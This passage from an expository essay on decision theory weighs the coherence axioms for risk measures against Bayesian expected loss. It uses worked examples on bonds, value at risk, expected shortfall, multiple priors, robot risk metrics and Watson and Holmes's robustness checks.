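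A strict Bayesian can agree that a particular utility function is foolish without accepting the four axioms as the remedy. If θ = 0.1 is absurd, she can choose a smaller θ or a function that becomes less risk averse with wealth. Neither change makes her certainty equivalents coherent. Coherence would require her to care only about the average amount of money lost, and Savage's axioms give no reason to do so. She may also deny that a risk measure has to be her decision rule. *On risk measures and decisions in insurance and finance* (2009) treats risk measures and decision principles as different levels. Risk measures quantify the danger in a situation, and decision principles, which often build on them, determine what to do about it.

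## The case for requiring the axioms

Artzner and colleagues originally developed the axioms for exchanges, regulators and managers who must decide how much money to demand before letting someone else hold a risky position. They summarized subadditivity as "a merger does not create extra risk" and gave four reasons for requiring it.

### Four reasons from exchanges and firms

An exchange asks each customer for a deposit, called margin, that depends on the measured risk of the customer's account. If its risk measure assigns the combined position X + Y more risk than the total for X and Y measured separately, a customer who wants both can hold them in two accounts and deposit less money against the same total position. Similarly, a firm that must hold capital against its measured risk could lower its requirement by splitting into two separately incorporated companies, which would leave less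 capital behind the same risks.

Another reason concerns firewalls, the legal barriers that protect one part of a group from the debts of another. Suppose two business units each hold £10 of capital, and one loses £15 while the other breaks even. With a firewall, the losing unit fails and its creditors lose £5. Without one, the other unit's capital covers the £5. Society can therefore demand less capital from a group without firewalls.

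The last reason is that subadditivity lets a manager control total risk by setting a separate limit for each trading desk. If she has £100 to cover the joint losses of two desks, she can give one a risk limit of £60 and the other £40. Their combined risk is then guaranteed to stay within £100, even if neither desk knows what the other is doing.

The arguments about split accounts and split firms depend on a conflict between the person who sets the requirement and the person who must meet it. A Bayesian who chooses for herself has no such conflict, since she bears X + Y however many accounts she opens. The firewall argument is about who pays when the money runs out, but an individual usually has no firewall between her savings and her debts.

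The argument about trading desks carries over best. Someone who breaks a large problem into parts and settles each part separately is in the manager's position and would like limits on the parts to add up to a limit on the whole. The entropic measure does not guarantee this. With θ = 0.1 per pound, two copies of the £10 coin bet each fit within a limit of £6.20, but together they have a risk of £14.34. Separate limits are a convenience, though, and a Bayesian who can calculate the expected loss of her complete plan does not need them. All four reasons also assume that merging positions does not change the losses, which may be false when a large position is hard to sell.

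### Two bonds and value at risk

The standard objection to VaR uses two bonds that default independently. Each loses £100 with probability 4 per cent and nothing otherwise. VaR is calculated at a tail probability of 5 per cent.

| | Each bond alone | Sum of the two | Both held together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | £4 | £8 | £8 |
| VaR at 5 per cent | £0 | £0 | £100 |
| Expected shortfall at 5 per cent | £80 | £160 | £103.20 |

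VaR is zero for a single bond because it defaults in only 4 per cent of cases, which is below the 5 per cent threshold. The probability that at least one of the pair defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 per cent, so the pair's VaR is £100. Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of cases. For a single bond, four-fifths of those cases are defaults, so expected shortfall is £80. For the pair, the worst 5 per cent consists of the 0.16 per cent of cases in which both bonds default and 4.84 per cent in which one does, so expected shortfall is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = £103.20.

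VaR is therefore a bad guide to spreading money. A person who buys two units of the first bond loses £200 with probability 4 per cent, yet her VaR is zero. If she buys one unit of each bond, her VaR is £100, so someone who minimises VaR would put everything in one bond. Expected shortfall is £160 for two units of the first bond and £103.20 for one of each, so someone who minimises it would spread her money.

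A risk-averse Bayesian would also spread her holdings. With a loss function ℓ, where ℓ(0) = 0, two units of one bond have an expected disutility of 0.04 × ℓ(200), and one unit of each has 0.0016 × ℓ(200) + 0.0768 × ℓ(100). Spreading has the lower expected disutility whenever ℓ(200) is more than twice ℓ(100), which is what risk aversion means here. This example is therefore evidence against VaR as a guide to choice, but it does not favour the four axioms over expected disutility. VaR violates subadditivity for these bonds only at tail probabilities from 4 per cent up to 7.84 per cent.

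### Coherent measures as worst cases over probabilities

A better argument for a Bayesian starts from the representation theorem, which the first section stated without proof. With finitely many states, a risk measure is coherent exactly when there is a set 𝒫 of probability distributions such that

ρ(X) = max E_P[X], where the maximum runs over the distributions P in 𝒫.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose ρ(X) is the largest expected loss over the set. Under any one distribution, the expected loss of X + Y is the sum of the two expected losses, and neither can exceed its own maximum. The largest expected loss of X + Y is therefore at most ρ(X) + ρ(Y), which is subadditivity. The other three axioms also hold, because multiplying a loss by a positive λ multiplies all its expected losses by λ, adding a sure loss of £5 adds £5 to each, and a loss that is larger in every state has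 a larger expectation under every distribution.

The other half is to find the distributions, given a measure that obeys the axioms. With n states, a loss is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. We call a loss acceptable if its risk is zero or less.

1. By homogeneity and subadditivity, sums and positive multiples of acceptable losses are acceptable. The acceptable losses therefore form a convex cone with its tip at the origin.
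2. For any loss X, translation invariance gives X − ρ(X) a risk of exactly zero, and any further sure loss would make it unacceptable. The point X − ρ(X) therefore lies on the boundary of the cone.
3. Through any boundary point of a convex cone one can draw a flat plane that also passes through the origin and leaves the whole cone on one side. The plane supplies a weight for each state. The weighted sum is zero for X − ρ(X) and at most zero for every acceptable loss.
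4. By monotonicity, a gain of £1 in one state and nothing elsewhere is acceptable, so no weight can be negative. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are a probability distribution P.
5. For any other loss Y, the position Y − ρ(Y) is acceptable, so E_P[Y] is at most ρ(Y). For X itself the two are equal.

Repeating this for every X produces the set 𝒫.

For expected shortfall at 5 per cent, the set contains every distribution that raises no state's probability by more than a factor of 20. The worst of these for the first bond raises that bond's default probability from 4 to 80 per cent, which gives the expected loss of £80, and the worst for the second bond does the same for the second. But no distribution in the set raises both to 80 per cent, because the probability that both default can rise only from 0.16 to 3.2 per cent. The worst distribution for the pair gives 3.2 per cent to a double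 default and 96.8 per cent to a single one, and the expected loss is again £103.20. Subadditivity holds because the same pessimistic distribution must be used for both bonds.

### A Bayesian who is unsure of her prior

The distributions in 𝒫 look like the priors of a person who cannot settle on one. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986; journal version 1989) gives axioms on preferences that imply such a set of priors. It begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People are indifferent between betting on black and on red from the same urn, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability for black in urn B can fit these preferences, because black and red would both have to be less likely than one half.

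Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision maker has a set of priors and judges an action by its lowest expected utility over the set, or equivalently, she minimises the largest expected disutility. She satisfies two unusual axioms, along with standard ones such as transitivity and monotonicity. Certainty independence, a weaker form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, requires her to rank two actions the same way after both are mixed with a third, but only when the third has the same consequence in every state. Uncertainty aversion requires that if she finds two actions equally good, she finds a random mixture of them at least as good. In the urn example, she can toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or on red, which makes her chance of winning exactly one half, whatever the urn contains.

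Subadditivity follows from these axioms. Let ρ be her measure of losses in points of disutility, and suppose that ρ(X) = ρ(Y). By uncertainty aversion, a half-and-half mixture is no worse than either:

ρ(X/2 + Y/2) ≤ ρ(X).

Certainty independence makes ρ positively homogeneous, so doubling both sides gives ρ(X + Y) ≤ 2ρ(X), which equals ρ(X) + ρ(Y). If X is worse than Y, one can add a sure loss to Y that makes the two equal, repeat the argument, and then subtract the sure loss from both sides. A set of priors follows from these properties by the same kind of separating-plane argument as in the proof above.

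This partly answers the objection that the axioms of rational choice never mention adding losses. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms do not mention it either, but they include a preference for hedging when probabilities are unknown, and subadditivity follows. However, this subadditivity applies to disutility. If a decision-maker's disutility is not proportional to money, her certainty equivalents in pounds are generally still not coherent, just as with a single prior. The four coherence axioms, applied to losses in pounds, describe someone who is risk-neutral when she knows the probabilities and cautious when she does not.

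Statisticians reached the same rule by another route. Herbert Robbins proposed it in 1951, and it is called Γ-minimax because Γ denotes the family of plausible priors. According to *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022), the decision maker chooses the action that is best against the least favourable prior in Γ. The rule becomes Wald's minimax rule when Γ contains every prior, and expected loss when Γ contains only one. Coherent measures have the same two extremes. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) treats Γ-minimax and Gilboa and Schmeidler's multiple priors as closely related ways to choose when data cannot determine some of the parameters. Peter Walley's theory of imprecise previsions also leads to sets of probabilities, and *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) notes that the members of the set may be the opinions of different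 experts.

The doubtful coin from the first section illustrates the rule. With a prior of 0.1 that the coin was two-headed, the decision maker accepted the £10 gamble on heads rather than pay £5.70 to avoid it. Suppose instead she will say only that this prior probability lies between 0.05 and 0.2. The probability of heads is then between 0.525 and 0.6, and the worst expected loss is £6, so she pays the £5.70.

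A strict Bayesian will say that she should average over her doubts. If she spreads her belief evenly between 0.05 and 0.2, her probability that the coin is two-headed is 0.125 and the expected loss is £5.63, so she accepts. Caution about the prior is an extra attitude that expected loss leaves out. The real disagreement is over whether a rational person may have it.

Γ-minimax choices are also sensitive to a constant term in the loss, a part that the policy does not change. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes this as a drawback that Γ-minimax shares with the full minimax rule. Suppose the person with the doubtful coin will lose another £100 if the coin is fair, whatever she does. The least favourable prior is now the one that makes a fair coin most likely. Under that prior, her expected loss is £5.25 + £95 = £100.25 if she accepts and £5.70 + £95 = £100.70 if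 she pays, so she accepts the gamble she refused before. A Bayesian with one prior would never switch, because the extra loss adds the same amount to both of her expected losses.

She can avoid the switch by comparing regrets, where an action's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss available in that state. The extra £100 then cancels. Her worst expected regret is £0.86 if she accepts and £0.67 if she pays, so she pays in both cases. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains that regret and loss give the same rule under a single prior but can differ under several, because the expected loss of someone who knows the state varies with the prior. But regret is not a risk measure of the loss alone, since it also depends on which other actions are available. A person can therefore use multiple priors without ranking actions by a coherent risk measure.

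### Subadditivity from disagreement between models

Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021), in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty*, derive subadditivity from a different attitude to unknown probabilities. Their risk measure takes both a loss and a probability model as inputs. Their condition, ambiguity sensitivity, applies when a manager blends the models of two analysts. The risk under the blended model must be at least as high as the same blend of the two separate risks. It must equal that blend for a bet on an event to which both analysts give the same probability, since they do not disagree about it.

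Suppose one analyst gives a bond a 2 per cent chance of losing £100, the other gives it 6 per cent, and the manager uses the average, 4 per cent. At a tail probability of 5 per cent, VaR is £0 under the first model and £100 under the second, averaging £50. VaR under the blended model is £0, which breaks the condition. Expected shortfall is £40 under the first model and £100 under the second, averaging £70. Under the blended model it is £80, which satisfies the condition.

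Fadina and colleagues prove that a measure is coherent if it satisfies this condition and four others. Two of the others are monotonicity and translation invariance. The third is that, under any one model, two losses with the same distribution have the same risk. The fourth is comonotonic additivity, which requires that if two losses always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks.

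The proof uses a function h, where h(p) is the risk of losing £1 with probability p. Under these conditions, the risk of any non-negative loss is the area under the curve h(P(X ≥ x)) as x increases from zero. For expected shortfall, h(p) is p/q, capped at 1. For VaR, it is 0 up to q and 1 beyond. The two bonds held together have a 7.84 per cent chance of losing at least £100 and a 0.16 per cent chance of losing £200, so their expected shortfall is 100 × 1 + 100 × 0.032, again £103.20.

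Ambiguity sensitivity requires h to be concave, meaning that each extra percentage point of probability adds no more risk than the one before. Concavity implies subadditivity. In the simplest case, two events with probabilities p and r cannot both happen, and h(p + r) is at most h(p) + h(r) because h is concave and starts at zero. VaR is not subadditive because its h jumps. *On Quantile Risk Measures and Their Domain* (2017) gives the same condition in terms of quantiles. A measure that averages quantiles of the loss is subadditive only if it is spectral, meaning that worse quantiles never get less weight than better ones.

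Fadina and colleagues use the theorem to argue for expected shortfall over VaR without assuming subadditivity. The argument works for that comparison because both measures satisfy comonotonic additivity, but it is much weaker for a Bayesian. A bet always rises and falls with a copy of itself, so comonotonic additivity already requires the doubled bet to have exactly twice the risk, which a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser denies.

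The entropic measure shows why the theorem needs comonotonic additivity. It is (1/θ) times the logarithm of an expectation, and the logarithm is concave, so blending two models never lowers the measure below the weighted average of its separate values. When the analysts agree about an event, blending their models does not change the measure. It therefore satisfies every condition of the theorem except comonotonic additivity, and it is not subadditive. A risk-averse Bayesian can be fully sensitive to disagreement between models, in this sense, and still reject subadditivity.

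### Should a robot obey the axioms?

Outside finance, the fullest case for the axioms comes from robotics. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, object to the two measures that robot designers used most, expected cost and worst-case cost. Nobody would ride in a self-driving car just because it does not crash on average, and a car that minimised its worst possible cost would never drive. Designers can also give large costs more weight, as expected-utility theory recommends, but Majumdar and Pavone warn that this soon becomes "cost function hacking".

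Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that demands a deposit from the owner before a robot may operate. The size of the deposit is the risk of the robot's uncertain costs. They require a risk measure to satisfy the four axioms of coherence, to be comonotonic additive, and to assign the same risk to costs with the same distribution. The measures that meet these conditions, which they call distortion risk metrics, are those in Fadina and colleagues' theorem. Each is a weighted average of expected shortfalls at different tail probabilities.

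To illustrate what goes wrong otherwise, they compare two cost distributions with the same probabilities:

| Probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controller's cost | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second controller's cost | 1 | 1.99 | 10 billion |

At a tail probability of 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR chooses the second. The axioms rule out this choice, even though the example doesn't involve adding two costs. By subadditivity and homogeneity, the average of many independent costs with the same distribution as X has at most the risk of X. As the number of costs grows, their average converges to the expected cost, so under a mild continuity condition ρ(X) cannot be less than E[X]. The second controller's expected cost is over 2 billion, while the first controller's risk cannot exceed 3. But minimising expected cost already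 gives the right answer here, and so does using any risk-averse disutility function.

Their other example concerns the mean plus the variance, a popular measure in robotics. Four disturbances are equally likely. One controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never more expensive, yet it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.4375, because the second varies less. This is a clear violation of monotonicity, which nobody in the dispute wants to give up. (Majumdar and Pavone also list translation invariance among the axioms that this measure breaks, which is a slip. A sure extra cost raises the mean by the same amount and leaves the variance alone.)

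They argue for subadditivity on the grounds that one robot can act as a hedge against the failure of another. For homogeneity they repeat the argument from a change of units, but the entropic measure also meets that requirement. Before stating any of the six axioms, they assume that all costs are in money. A Bayesian who measures losses by how much they matter rejects that assumption. The imaginary agency is again a regulator setting a requirement for someone else.

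Majumdar and Pavone themselves have doubts about subadditivity in low-level control. A humanoid robot may have to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, with a separate penalty for each. The sum of the two separate risks has no clear meaning, since the robot cannot do one task without the other. They ask whether other axioms should replace subadditivity and comonotonic additivity for such tasks.

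### All-or-nothing portfolios

Defenders of subadditivity often say that it rewards diversification. But Brandtner (2013), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk, spectral risk measures and (non-)diversification in portfolio selection problems*, concluded that for investors who trade off expected return against a spectral risk measure, "diversification is never optimal" if a risk-free asset exists. Without one, such investors diversify only to a limited degree.

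A small example illustrates the result and its cause. Suppose someone has £100 and can put x pounds into an asset that gains 30 per cent or loses 10 per cent with equal probability. The rest stays in cash. By homogeneity, the risk of her position is x times the risk of £1 in the asset. She minimises risk by investing nothing if the risk of £1 is positive and everything if it is negative. Brandtner adds a term for expected return, but this does not help because that term is also proportional to x.

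| What she minimises | Amount invested |
|---|---|
| Expected shortfall, q = 0.6 | £0 |
| Expected shortfall, q = 0.7 | £100 |
| Entropic measure, θ = 0.1 per pound | £27.47 |
| Entropic measure, θ = 0.05 per pound | £54.93 |

The switch occurs at q = 2/3, and she does not strictly prefer to invest half at any value of q. Brandtner, Kürsten and Rischau (2018), in *Entropic risk measures and their comparative statics in portfolio selection*, found the same contrast between two versions of the entropic measure. The coherent version produces all-or-nothing investment, and the ordinary convex version does not.

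If she can borrow without limit, she has no best portfolio when q is above 2/3, because every extra borrowed pound lowers her expected shortfall. Herdegen and Khan (2020), in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, call this situation ρ-arbitrage and prove that only a measure as conservative as the worst case can exclude it in general. For expected shortfall, they show that ρ-arbitrage is absent exactly when there are probabilities under which every asset earns the risk-free return on average, every state remains possible, and each state's probability is less than 1/q times its original value. In the example, the only probabilities that give the risk-free return on average are 0.25 for the gain and 0.75 for the loss. These make the loss 1.5 times as likely, so the test fails when q is 2/3 or more, which agrees with the direct calculation.

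Brandtner's phrase is easy to overread, however. Suppose there are two such assets, independent of each other, and q = 0.6. The expected shortfall of £100 in either asset is £3.33, so she would not hold one alone. With £50 in each, it is −£1.67, and no other division of the £100 does better, so she invests it all and splits it equally. A coherent measure can therefore favour spreading money across risky assets, but it cannot favour keeping some of it back. In that respect it resembles risk neutrality, under which she would also invest all £100. Brandtner attributes the pattern to a regulatory idea of diversification that differs from the trade-off between reward and risk in ordinary portfolio theory.

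Coherent measures also have odd implications for how cautious a person is. Brandtner and Kürsten (2014) found in *Decision making with Conditional Value-at-Risk and spectral risk measures* that raising the risk parameter of some standard spectral measures can lower what a person would pay for insurance. Brandtner and colleagues found that under the coherent entropic measure, an investor who acquires an unrelated background risk always puts more into the risky asset, though most people would expect her to put in less. The convex entropic measure leaves her investment unchanged, but it has a problem too, since with two risky assets an investor with a higher θ may hold more of the riskier one.

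Anyone who wants convexity cannot drop homogeneity and keep subadditivity. If an empty position has zero risk, then under convexity doubling a position at least doubles its risk, and under subadditivity it at most doubles it. Risk must then be proportional to the size of the position, which again leads to all-or-nothing portfolios. An investor who wants her risk measure to make her hold some cash therefore has to choose convexity without subadditivity, as Föllmer and Schied did.

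## Using risk measures as checks on a Bayesian decision

A decision maker can choose an action by expected loss and then calculate risk measures for the same actions to find out how easily her choice would change. Watson and Holmes recommend this because they assume that the probability model is wrong. If a small error in the probabilities would make another action better, she should know that before she acts.

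### The CVaR crossing point

Expected shortfall, or CVaR, equals the expected loss when the tail probability q is 1 and grows more pessimistic as q falls. Watson and Holmes suggest lowering q from 1 until the action with the smallest expected loss no longer has the smallest expected shortfall. The value of q where this happens is the crossing point. It is easy to find from m simulated losses for each action, because the expected shortfall at q = k/m is the average of the k largest losses.

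In the doubtful coin example from the first section, the decision maker gives heads a probability of 0.55 before any toss. She therefore accepts the £10 gamble, with an expected loss of £5.50, rather than pay £5.70 to avoid it. For q above 0.55, the gamble's expected shortfall is 5.50/q, which reaches £5.70 at q = 0.965. The choice is fragile because this value is very close to 1. If avoiding the gamble cost £9, the expected shortfall would reach that amount at q = 0.61.

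She can also interpret these numbers in terms of probabilities, because expected shortfall is the largest expected loss she can reach without raising any state's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. A factor of 1/0.965 raises the probability of heads from 0.55 to 0.57, where the gamble's expected cost is exactly £5.70. With the £9 fee, the probability of heads would have to reach 0.90. A Bayesian can therefore use the crossing point to measure how wrong she would have to be about the coin, without adopting the attitude to risk that expected shortfall expresses.

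Watson and Holmes apply the check to a fictitious health decision devised by the statisticians Gianluca Baio and Philip Dawid. A health service can fund a new vaccine or keep the status quo, in which patients visit their doctor and take medication. The model has 28 uncertain parameters. Some outcomes are measured in pounds and others in quality-adjusted years of life, so the analyst needs an exchange rate between the two, called the willingness to pay. In their 2015 draft, Watson and Holmes set it at £21,000 per quality-adjusted year. The status quo then has a slightly lower expected loss than the vaccine, but its losses are more spread out and its worst losses are larger, so its CVaR is higher.

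A Bayesian may use any rule, including CVaR, to choose between actions with equal expected loss, but here following CVaR would mean accepting a higher expected loss. The objections to using a risk measure as a decision rule would then apply. She could instead collect more data about the parameters behind the worst outcomes, or ask whether her loss function gives those outcomes enough weight.

These checks compare one action with another and never add the losses of two actions, so they don't use subadditivity directly. Positive homogeneity and translation invariance do matter. As *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* notes, a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function is unique only up to a positive multiple and an added constant. A Bayesian can therefore multiply all her losses by 100, or add 5 to each, and still describe the same preferences. The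 crossing point should not move when she does so, and these two axioms guarantee that it doesn't. VaR satisfies both, as well as monotonicity, so its failure of subadditivity is no reason to leave it out of the checks.

### The worst distribution nearby

Expected shortfall limits how much the probability of any single state may grow. The formal method in Watson and Holmes's article limits the total change. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is another name for the relative entropy that appears in the entropic measure's penalty. If P is the decision maker's posterior distribution and P′ is an alternative, the divergence is

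D(P′‖P) = Σ P′(s) × log(P′(s)/P(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. It is zero if the distributions agree and positive otherwise. For each action, Watson and Holmes find the largest expected loss among all distributions within a divergence C of the posterior:

ρ_C(X) = max E_P′[X], over every P′ with D(P′‖P) ≤ C.

For the gamble "lose £10 on heads" with a fair coin, an alternative distribution is another probability p of heads, and its divergence is p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p)). With C = 0.1, the largest permitted p is about 0.72, so the worst expected loss is about £7.20.

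The divergence is also the amount that each observation adds, on average, to the log odds in favour of P′ if P′ is true. For a coin with a 0.72 chance of heads, it would take about 23 tosses to reach odds of 10 to 1 against a fair coin, since log(10)/0.1 is 23. For the doubtful coin, a divergence of 0.0008 is enough to move the chance of heads from 0.55 to 0.57 and reverse the choice. Detecting that difference at the same odds would take about 2,800 tosses.

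The worst distribution has a simple form. One multiplies the probability of each state by exp(θX(s)), where X(s) is the loss in that state, and rescales the results to add up to one. The number θ is positive and depends on C. If P_θ denotes this exponentially tilted distribution, then for any P′

E_P′[X] = (1/θ) × (log E_P[exp(θX)] + D(P′‖P) − D(P′‖P_θ)).

The first term in the bracket does not depend on P′. The second can be at most C, and the third reduces the total unless P′ is P_θ. So if θ is chosen so that the divergence of P_θ from P is exactly C, no permitted distribution gives a larger expected loss than P_θ. For the fair coin, θ = 0.094 per pound raises the odds of heads from 1 to 2.57, which is a probability of 0.72.

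For small C, the worst expected loss is roughly the original expected loss plus √(2C) standard deviations of the loss. This follows from Watson and Holmes's proof that the expected loss under P_θ rises at a rate equal to the variance of the loss as θ increases from zero. For the fair coin, this approximation gives 5 + 0.447 × 5 = £7.24, close to the exact £7.20. So if two actions have nearly equal expected losses, as in the vaccination example, the one with more variable losses has the higher worst expected loss even at a small C.

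The method gives much more weight to rare disasters than expected shortfall does. Setting C = 0.1 raises the probability of heads by a factor of 1.44, but it can raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to almost 40 in 1,000. Expected shortfall with a factor of 1.44 would raise it only to 1.44 in 1,000. An action with a small chance of catastrophe may therefore pass a check based on expected shortfall but fail one based on this method.

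### How to read a fragile result

An easily reversed choice is not always a serious problem. Watson and Holmes give the example of a breast cancer screening programme, where the planner chooses the age at the first screen and the interval between screens. Under their model, the best schedule starts at 59 and repeats every 15 months. A very small C is enough to make a different schedule better, but similar schedules have nearly equal expected losses, so choosing the wrong one adds little expected loss. Watson and Holmes call a choice "decision robust" if it survives changes to the model and "loss robust" if its expected loss hardly changes, so the screening schedule is loss robust but not decision robust.

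The result also depends on C, and Watson and Holmes call its calibration an open problem. One approach, which they take from the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, is to allow only alternatives that a statistical test would often confuse with the original model, given the amount of data. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn against allowing for so many kinds of mistake that little useful can be said about the decision.

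Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, object that a fixed C can give a false impression of robustness when there is a lot of data. Suppose that 10,000 tosses produced 5,000 heads, and the unknown state is the coin's long-run frequency of heads. The posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.005, so C = 0.1 raises the expected frequency only from 0.500 to 0.502, and the worst expected loss from the £10 gamble is £5.02. If the unknown state is instead the next toss, the same C gives £7.20 for the same gamble. The £5.02 figure would be just as low if the model were badly wrong, for instance because someone had since swapped the coin.

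They are also puzzled that each action has its own worst distribution, which makes sense to them for evaluating a given action but less so for choosing a new one. Watson and Holmes's article contains a partial answer, because it also finds the worst distribution for the difference between two actions' losses. Both actions are then evaluated under the same probabilities, and any loss common to the two cancels, such as the extra £100 that reversed a Γ-minimax choice in the previous section.

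Another check in the article draws many random distributions from a Dirichlet process centred on the posterior and counts how often each action has the smallest expected loss. The larger the parameter α, the closer the draws stay to the posterior. For the doubtful coin, the gamble is the better choice in about 65 per cent of draws at α = 100 and in almost all of them at α = 10,000. In the vaccination decision, the worst-case method favoured the vaccine at a very small C, but under the random draws the status quo remained more likely to be best even for small α. The random distributions can raise or lower the expected loss, whereas the worst-case method includes only errors that increase it.

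### A coherent measure in Watson and Holmes's own method

With C fixed, ρ_C is the largest expected loss over a fixed set of distributions, so by the representation theorem it is a coherent risk measure. Amir Ahmadi-Javid published it in 2012 under the name "entropic value at risk". Watson and Holmes doubt that coherence is appropriate for Bayesian decision theory in general, but the check they recommend obeys all four coherence axioms. For the two gambles in their footnote, ρ_C is £7.20 for each and £10 for the pair, which is less than the sum of £14.40.

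Watson and Holmes object to requiring the axioms, yet they arrive at a subadditive measure by asking which nearby model would be worst. These positions don't contradict each other, because asking that question about any fixed set of models gives a subadditive measure, even if subadditivity was never a requirement.

A small change in the method removes the property. Instead of limiting the divergence to C, one can allow every distribution and subtract a penalty of D(P′‖P)/θ from its expected loss, with θ fixed. By the identity above, the tilted distribution P_θ is again the worst, and the result is the entropic measure, which violates subadditivity. Embrechts, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes risk, elicitability, and the Expected Shortfall*, give a formula, due to Hans Föllmer and Thomas Knispel, that connects the two:

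ρ_C(X) = min over θ > 0 of {(1/θ) log E[exp(θX)] + C/θ}.

The table compares the two forms for £10 bets on fair coins.

| Position | Limit fixed, C = 0.1 | Penalty fixed, θ = 0.1 per pound |
|---|---|---|
| One bet | £7.20 | £6.20 |
| One on heads and one on tails, same toss | £10.00 | £10.00 |
| Two bets on separate tosses | £13.14 | £12.40 |
| Two bets on heads, same toss | £14.40 | £14.34 |

The last row shows the reason for the difference. When the stake doubles under a fixed limit, the worst probability of heads stays at 0.72, so the risk exactly doubles. Under a fixed penalty, the larger loss justifies a larger distortion, so the worst probability of heads rises from 0.73 to 0.88 and the risk more than doubles.

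### Theorem 4.2 and its critics

Watson and Holmes argue for the Kullback–Leibler divergence with their Theorem 4.2, which shows that it is the only one in a family of divergences that makes the worst-case distribution update coherently. But they state the theorem for the form with a fixed penalty, which is not a coherent risk measure.

Suppose that two batches of data each add £10 to the loss if the state is "heads", and the posterior probability of heads is 0.5. With θ fixed at 0.1, each batch multiplies the odds of heads by e, or 2.72, so the final odds are e² and the probability is 0.88. Processing both batches at once gives the same answer. With C fixed at 0.1, processing both batches at once gives a probability of 0.72. Processing them one at a time gives 0.72 after the first batch and 0.90 after the second, because the second step allows a further divergence of 0.1. Fixing C therefore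 gives a coherent risk measure without update coherence, while fixing θ gives update coherence without a coherent risk measure.

Robert and Rousseau doubt that update coherence is needed in this setting. They found it natural in the paper by Bissiri and colleagues, which aimed to build a posterior from a loss function. But they cannot see why one would construct a worst distribution from part of the data and then update it with the rest. In their view, the worst distribution has meaning only once all the data are in, and they know of no equivalent to update coherence in ordinary estimation.

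Grünwald (2016), in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses*, accepts the worst-case method when the loss concerns something still unknown. But some of Watson and Holmes's losses depend on data the decision maker has already seen, and guarding against the worst case for those losses seems unnatural to him because they are no longer uncertain. He also notes that Watson and Holmes recover the updating rule of Bissiri and colleagues only by switching to the distribution with the *smallest* expected loss, and that they give little explanation for the switch.

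These objections make the theorem less relevant when the method is used as a check. Its proof assumes that the loss from all the data is the sum of the losses from the two batches, and a loss that depends only on the next toss cannot be split this way. The theorem therefore covers the case in which Grünwald sees least reason to consider the worst distribution. A decision maker who runs the check once, after collecting her data, can use either form.

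McAlinn and Takanashi later gave a different reason for preferring a fixed penalty. They study a person who chooses a distribution over actions and is penalized for moving away from a default distribution. They require that two independent problems with separate losses not affect each other, and prove that, within a broad family of divergences, only Kullback–Leibler satisfies this. The table shows that separate bets also leave each other unaffected in the worst-case setting when θ is fixed, since bets on separate tosses have a combined risk of £12.40, twice that of a single bet. With C fixed, adding an unrelated second bet lowers the worst probability of heads on the first toss from 0.72 to 0.66, because the two tosses must share one limit. A fixed limit therefore makes her judgement of one gamble depend on which others she considers with it.

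### Expected shortfall as a minimised expected loss

Expected shortfall has a more direct link to Bayesian decision theory. The mathematicians R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed that

ES(X) = min over x of {x + E[max(X − x, 0)]/q}.

This is the optimized certainty equivalent from the second section with a particular disutility function. It is also the solution to a standard problem in statistics, in which someone chooses a number x before learning X and then suffers a loss that depends on both. Here the loss is x plus 1/q pounds for every pound by which X exceeds x. The best choice of x is the value at risk, and its expected loss is the expected shortfall. For gamble A at q = 0.4, the expected loss is £12.50 if x is £0, £11.25 if x is £5, and £10 if x is £10, which is the best choice.

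Suppose a person really must set money aside now and will pay £2.50 for each pound she later falls short. If she chooses an action and a reserve together by minimising expected loss, she is making an ordinary Bayesian decision, and she ends up with the action that has the smallest expected shortfall. This is consistent with the earlier point that such a person does not judge positions by one fixed function of her final wealth, because she applies expected loss to pairs of a position and a reserve, and the best reserve differs from one position to another. If shortfalls do not cost her 1/q per pound, the formula is no reason for her to choose that q.

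Embrechts and colleagues ask which other risk measures have this form. They call the smallest expected loss a "Bayes risk measure" if the best x rises by £5 whenever the loss X rises by £5 in every state. The term comes from statistical decision theory, and using it does not require Bayesian beliefs. They prove that a coherent Bayes risk measure must be a weighted average of expected shortfall and expected loss. They use translation invariance to write the loss as x + v(X − x) for some function v. Monotonicity lets them take v to be increasing, convexity lets them take it to be convex, and positive homogeneity lets them take it to consist of two straight pieces that meet at zero. Every such v gives one of these weighted averages.

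They single out expected shortfall by adding a continuity condition, which requires that the risk of a position not exceed the limit of the risks of positions that approach it. They add it because a consistent statistical approximation should not understate the true risk. But expected loss violates this condition. Suppose a position gains £n with probability 1/n and nothing otherwise. Its expected loss is −£1 for every n, yet as n grows the position approaches one that never pays anything, which has an expected loss of zero. The expected shortfall at 5 per cent is zero from n = 2 onwards. A regulator may well want to ignore increasingly rare jackpots. But the condition rules out a Bayesian's own criterion, so the weaker result with the weighted averages is more relevant to her.

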